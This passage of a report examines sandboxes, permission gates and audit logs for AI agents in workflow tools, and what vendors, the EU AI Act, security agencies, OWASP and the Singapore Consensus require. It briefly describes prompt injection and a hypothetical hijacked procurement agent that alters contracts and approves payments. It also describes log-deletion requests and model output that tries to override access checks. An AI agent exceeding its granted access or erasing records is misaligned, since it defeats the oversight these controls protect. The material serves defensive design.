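A weak sandbox is worse for a firm than none only if it leads people to take more risks. A user who believes the agent is confined may give it more files and stop checking its work, and vendors present less supervision as one of a sandbox's benefits.

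Some vendors try to prevent this by being open about the limits of their controls. The documentation for Zed, a code editor with a sandbox for agents, warns that the operating system and Zed's code may contain bugs. It also says that if the user lets an agent write to the home folder, the sandbox will not stop harmful changes there. According to Sophos, OpenClaw's documentation says that its sandbox is not a perfect security boundary.

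Such warnings help only the people who read them, and a product's name can mislead everyone else. Verma's example is Kubernetes Agent Sandbox, an open-source tool for running agents on clusters of machines. It is secure only if the cluster isolates containers at the kernel level, and most clusters do not. LangChain sells a competing sandbox, but buyers can check this claim themselves. Vendors could reduce false confidence by designing the product to show which limits are active while the agent works, and to refuse to run code if the sandbox fails to start.

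### Dependence on one vendor

Controls built into a platform apply only on that platform. If the invoice agent runs behind AWS's gate and passes part of the job to a workflow in another company's tool, the payment rule does not apply to that part. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has not settled how an agent should identify itself across platforms, and calls for common standards.

Moving to another vendor can also mean rebuilding the controls, because a firm cannot simply copy the settings it has tuned for one vendor to another. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the documentation of four large vendors, mostly as it stood on 22 May 2026, and found that each filters its models' output differently. AWS sells a configurable layer, Anthropic applies its own rules on its servers, OpenAI offers a separate free service that developers can call, and Google lets developers set a threshold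 for each type of harm.

Open-source components reduce the problem. The Cedar language has joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts shared software projects, and Anthropic has published the code of Claude Code's sandbox, so outsiders can inspect it. But although Cedar is open source, a Cedar rule written for AgentCore refers to AWS's own gateway and user types, so a firm moving to another platform would have to rewrite it.

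A firm whose agent tool has no built-in controls may still depend on a vendor, because it still needs a sandbox. LangChain's sandbox, for example, uses the same interface and login as LangChain's other paid services.

Limits set in the systems the agent connects to are the easiest to carry over to a new platform. If the accounting database gives the agent an account that can only add rows to one table, that limit holds whichever tool the agent runs in. The firm should set such limits even if its platform has a good policy gate, because they will still apply if the firm changes vendors.

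### Should frameworks stay neutral?

Some toolmakers argue that a framework should help developers build agents and leave isolation to whoever deploys them. LangChain has written this view into its rules for reporting security flaws. It does not treat prompt injection on its own as a vulnerability, because its frameworks are not designed to protect against a manipulated model. It also treats running the code a developer supplies as expected behaviour. However, it accepts reports about flaws in a framework's default behaviour, so it takes responsibility for its own code and defaults.

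LangChain's *Security policy* tells developers to restrict permissions, consider a sandbox, and assume that the model may use any credential in every way the credential allows. The documentation for Deep Agents, LangChain's ready-made agent, describes its approach as "trust the LLM". The phrase is misleading, because LangChain also tells developers not to expect the model to police itself and to enforce limits in the tools or the sandbox.

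There is a good case for leaving security controls to developers when the tool is a library, a collection of code that they build into their own programs. The library's maintainers can't know whether an agent will look up the weather or make payments, or whether the developer already runs everything on an isolated server. A compulsory sandbox could duplicate that protection or conflict with it.

The case for leaving isolation to the operator is weaker for a finished application such as Langflow, which also does this. Langflow does not separate users who share one running copy, and its documentation describes the settings for who can see a workflow as "designed for usability, not security enforcement". An office worker who marks a workflow as private could easily assume that the setting enforces security. Langflow's later decision to restrict custom code by default suggests that its developers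 no longer rely entirely on the operator.

Zechner's coding agent, Pi, is the clearest example of neutrality. It can read any file and run any command that its user can, and it never asks for permission. Zechner reasons that everybody turns permission prompts off to get work done, so Pi might as well start without them. Users who are uncomfortable with this can run Pi in an isolated environment. Pi's documentation describes four ways to do this, and the table shows what each still requires of the user.

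| Option | What it isolates | What the user still has to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Docker container | All of Pi | Code inside can read any credentials passed into the container |
| Docker Sandboxes | All of Pi | Logging in from inside puts a real credential in the sandbox |
| OpenShell | All of Pi | It needs a separate gateway, and a remote sandbox needs files copied in and out |
| Gondolin | Pi's built-in tools and the user's own commands | Other add-ons may still run on the host, and commands can read keys in environment variables |

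Pi can also change the original files in the first option, and in any other that shares a folder with write access. The documentation is unusually clear about these gaps, and a programmer could probably use it to choose well, but most accounts departments could not. Neutrality therefore suits a tool for experts better than one for office work.

Zechner cares about being able to see what an agent does, and criticises Claude Code for hiding the work of its sub-agents, the helpers an agent starts for part of a task. Pi shows which sources the agent read and can export whole sessions. These features serve some of the purposes of an audit log, but an agent with full access to the user's files could presumably alter any record stored there.

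There are commercial interests on this side of the argument too. LangChain gives its frameworks away and sells a sandbox, so it has a reason to keep isolation out of the free product. Verma argues on the company's blog that most agents probably need a sandbox. The two positions are consistent, but developers who use only the free framework have to find or build the protection that LangChain recommends.

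### What the large vendors supply

Ansari compared four large vendors and rated only OpenAI as clearly supplying its own sandbox for agents' tools. OpenAI's Sandbox Agents feature gives an agent an isolated environment with files, commands and installed software. Ansari says the other three, AWS, Anthropic and Google, mostly tell customers how to provide a sandbox themselves. For example, Anthropic offers tools for running commands and operating a computer, but developers have to supply the environment where those tools run.

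This is too simple for at least two of the vendors. Ansari also lists usage limits for a code-execution sandbox at Google, including 1,000 runs a minute, which suggests that Google supplies one for some purposes. Anthropic leaves the sandbox to developers who build on its models, but includes one in Claude Code and Cowork. Ansari studied AWS's documentation in less detail than the other three vendors'.

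Anthropic advises matching the strength of isolation to the user's ability to supervise, and its own split follows this advice. A drag-and-drop AI workflow tool attracts many people who cannot judge whether a command is safe, so by this standard it should have strong isolation by default.

Ansari found that all four vendors supply permission controls, but much of the evidence consists of checks on the format of a tool call. Such a check can confirm that a payment request contains an account and an amount, but not that the firm allows the payment, so an invoice agent could still send 900 to the wrong supplier. The count therefore overstates how many vendors offer controls that enforce real policy limits.

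### Who knows the risks, and who can do the work?

A firm that deploys an agent knows things that the toolmaker can't, such as which suppliers are genuine, how large a normal invoice is and which records the firm could not operate without. NVIDIA therefore advises organisations to adapt its recommended controls to their own uses and tolerance for risk.

That knowledge helps a firm write the rules but not the software that enforces them. Pirch and colleagues found that securely running the agents they tested takes detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration. LangChain suggests that developers consult their company's security team, but many small firms do not have one.

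The toolmaker can build the sandbox, the gate and the log, and set cautious defaults. The deployer can then choose the folders, accounts, spending limits and approvers. An administrator should be able to loosen a default that does not fit, and the log should record the change. This division of work does not determine who is legally responsible when something goes wrong.

Small open-source projects may struggle to do even the toolmaker's share of the security work. A sandbox has to work on several operating systems, and security reports take time to check. LangChain's reporting programme had received 190 submissions by early December 2026 and accepted 25, and it refuses AI-generated reports that the submitter hasn't verified. LangChain has paid staff to sort through submissions, but a volunteer project could spend much of its time on even a fraction as many.

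Such a project can use an existing sandbox instead of writing its own. Bubblewrap, gVisor and Claude Code's sandbox code are all free to use. The team still has to connect the sandbox to its tool and help users when it fails. If that is too much work, the project can ship with code execution turned off. That default takes little effort to maintain, and people who need the feature can turn it on once they have set up a container.

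## What do laws, standards and official guidance ask for?

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk, and not before December 2027. Guidance and standards written for agents go further and call for isolation, permissions enforced outside the model, and audit logs. They are voluntary, and most do not specify that vendors must enable these controls by default.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

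The EU AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it at work. *Article 12* requires every high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people notice when the system becomes dangerous or has changed substantially. They must also support the provider's monitoring after sale and the deployer's monitoring during use.

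Providers must keep any logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. A firm that runs a workflow tool on its own servers would hold the logs itself, while the vendor of a hosted platform may hold them for its customers.

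Article 12 lists specific log fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out which events to log. The article does not mention permission decisions or tamper-evidence, so its wording alone would not rule out a log that an administrator can rewrite.

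*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a good technical log does not meet the article's requirements when people and AI systems work together, because a record of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors may not show who was supposed to check a decision or whether anyone did. This is an interpretation of the law, not a ruling.

The logging duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and a year later for products under Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its stated reasons were late technical standards and late national arrangements for checking compliance, which had made the rules more burdensome than expected. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original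 deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Which workflow tools the Act covers

Whether a workflow tool is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, and containing an agent does not alone make it high-risk. A tool can qualify if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under certain EU product laws. It can also qualify if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, which includes filtering job applications but not paying suppliers.

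The logging duties therefore don't apply to the invoice agent. They would normally apply if the same firm used the same tool to build an agent that shortlists job applicants.

Providers cannot rely on this distinction if they advertise their product for every purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system presented as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently limits its use or excludes high-risk uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples promote it. For instance, if the terms prohibit use in recruitment but the provider offers a template for ranking CVs, the system would presumably still count as high-risk.

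If the toolmaker does properly exclude recruitment and the firm builds the shortlisting agent anyway, the firm has changed the system's purpose and may take on the provider's duties. It would then have to make sure the system can log events, as well as keep the logs, which is much easier if the tool already records what its agents do.

The Commission published the draft for comment on 19 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

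### Advice from six security agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate led the work on *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with two US agencies, CISA and the National Security Agency, and the cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) dates it to 1 May. The agencies advise organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably rule out an agent that can make payments on its own.

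One of their hypothetical cases resembles the invoice workflow. A firm gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

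On permissions, the agencies want developers to give each agent its own cryptographic identity and the narrowest role that its approved tasks allow. Vendors and operators should check authority for every request at a central point, and the agent must not be able to change its own privileges. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a person has to approve an action. The agencies also want credentials to expire when a job is complete. Under that rule, the old token on PocketOS's disk would probably have expired before the agent found it.

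The agencies' advice on isolation is less firm. They advise vendors and operators to isolate agents "where possible", separate the high-risk ones, and run agents where they cannot write to the logs. They advise developers and vendors to test agents in sandboxes before release and build in "containment mechanisms" that limit the damage from unexpected behaviour. They do not say that a product's code sandbox must be on by default.

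The agencies are clearer about logs. They say developers and vendors should "integrate comprehensive artefact logging mechanisms by default", covering the agent's actions and decisions, and record its use of tools in a form people can read. If anyone asks an agent to delete logs, the system should hold the request until a person has reviewed it. This addresses another of the agencies' examples, in which an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs.

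The agencies acknowledge that complete logs of agents' work are large, repetitive and hard to search. They recommend storage-efficient logging but do not specify which details a firm can safely leave out. In a follow-up on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again advised organisations to log agents' actions and outcomes, and to have a way to stop an agent during a task.

### OWASP's testable requirements

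OWASP, a community that publishes free security standards, lists 191 requirements in version 1.0 of its AI Security Verification Standard. An assessor can check them one by one, whereas general advice such as "apply least privilege" is difficult to audit. The standard is meant for developers, architects, security engineers and auditors. Level 1 is for every AI application, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 is for settings such as critical infrastructure. OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most systems in live use.

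Jing notes that, for agents, the standard requires application logic or a policy engine, not the model, to enforce access decisions. *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, an earlier draft of the chapter on agents, gives the example that model output such as "the user is allowed to do this" must not override an access check.

The requirement applies only to what enforces a rule. A firm could therefore have a model translate its payment policy into Cedar, as AgentCore allows, and still meet the requirement, because ordinary code would enforce the resulting policy.

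The draft chapter sets out the following requirements for the three controls, and for human approval:

| Control | Level 1 | Added at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Each tool runs in isolation, with only the file, network and system access it needs | The platform enforces the privileges and limits that each tool declares |
| Permissions | Software limits which tools the agent may call and which inputs it may supply | The model never makes access decisions, and software checks authority again on every call |
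| Approval | A person must approve privileged or irreversible actions, such as financial transfers | Each approval covers one exact action, works once and expires |
| Audit log | No general requirement in this chapter | The log is tamper-evident and shows who acted, for whom, under which rule and with what result |

An invoice agent makes consequential decisions, so it belongs at level 2 in OWASP's draft. The firm would need a person to approve every transfer, including the 420 that the Cedar rule in the earlier example allows automatically. This is stricter than a spending limit, and the firm would have to watch for approval fatigue if it pays hundreds of small invoices.

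The final version covers the same ground. Its requirements include tool isolation, human approval for high-impact actions, agent identity and run-time authorisation, according to Beard in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*. Beard works for LRQA, which sells security testing and so benefits when firms adopt a standard that calls for it. On 2 September 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a separate standard for securing agents, the Agent Control Standard.

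### The Singapore Consensus on who does what

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of large AI developers. It is a research agenda, not a policy document, but a companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. One is auditability, which means authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions while it works and afterwards.

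The companion report divides this work between agent developers and deployers. Developers should build the logging, including a view where users can inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers should adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs and make them tamper-evident. When several agents share a task, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their records consistent.

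This division of responsibility leaves a gap for firms without security staff. A developer could follow the advice and still supply a log that anyone can edit, because making it tamper-evident is the deployer's job.

The companion report assigns responsibility for sandboxing to whoever controls the product that people use. An agent developer that sells a finished product should enforce isolation, but if the customer assembles the agent, the customer and its cloud platform should do so. By this test, the vendor of a hosted workflow tool should be the one to isolate the code, while the maker of a library could leave that to the developers who use it.

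Bengio and colleagues report that several governments now recommend least privilege for agents. Singapore's media regulator wants developers to limit the tools available to each agent. China's industry ministry advises deployers not to run agents with administrator privileges. The companion report calls least privilege a baseline for agent security but says it is "not yet an enforceable regulation".

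### The US project on agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has a project, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, that examines how to identify agents reliably. As quoted by Bengio and colleagues, the centre believes that organisations will not get the benefits of agents without understanding how identification, authentication and authorisation apply to them. The project explores how to apply these principles and does not require vendors to enable any controls. NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026.

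Identity is especially hard to manage for agents that exist for only one task. Software may create, copy and delete them too quickly for permanent credentials to be practical, so they need temporary ones. The audit log then has to keep each agent's identity and chain of delegation after the agent is deleted. Otherwise an investigator might find a payment by an agent that no longer appears in any register.

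NIST's general catalogue of security controls already includes one, cited by Jing, that protects audit information from unauthorised changes and deletion. That control does not cover records lost by accident, which is how records were lost in Jing's tests.

### Who has to switch the controls on?

CISA and its partner agencies promote a broader policy called "secure by design". Its central idea is that software makers should take over much of the security work they have left to customers. For workflow tools, that would favour vendors that ship code isolation and logging switched on over vendors whose manuals explain how to add them.

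The policy is voluntary, so a customer cannot use it to force a vendor to change a default. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. Some toolmakers also prefer to leave isolation to whoever deploys the agent.

The joint guidance recommends secure by design, but its own recommendations only partly shift the work to software makers. It asks them for default logging, yet assigns isolation to vendors and operators together. The other documents also differ in how much they expect of the vendor:

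| Document | Status | Whom it addresses | Does it require the control by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | The ability to log must be built in, but Article 12 does not expressly say it must be on at delivery |
| Joint guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate, 1 May 2026 | Advice | Developers, vendors and operators | Yes for logging, but not expressly for a code sandbox |
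| OWASP standard, version 1.0 | Voluntary | Developers, architects, security engineers and auditors | No, the controls must work in the system under assessment, whoever turned them on |
| Singapore Consensus by Bengio and colleagues, July 2026 | Expert advice | Developers, deployers and cloud platforms | No, it divides the tasks among them |

A firm can make a voluntary requirement binding on its supplier by writing it into the purchase contract, and OWASP suggests using its requirements to assess vendors. The invoice firm could require isolated code execution, a policy gate and a tamper-evident log. It should also require the supplier to deliver all three switched on, because a product would still meet OWASP's requirements if the firm had to set them up itself.
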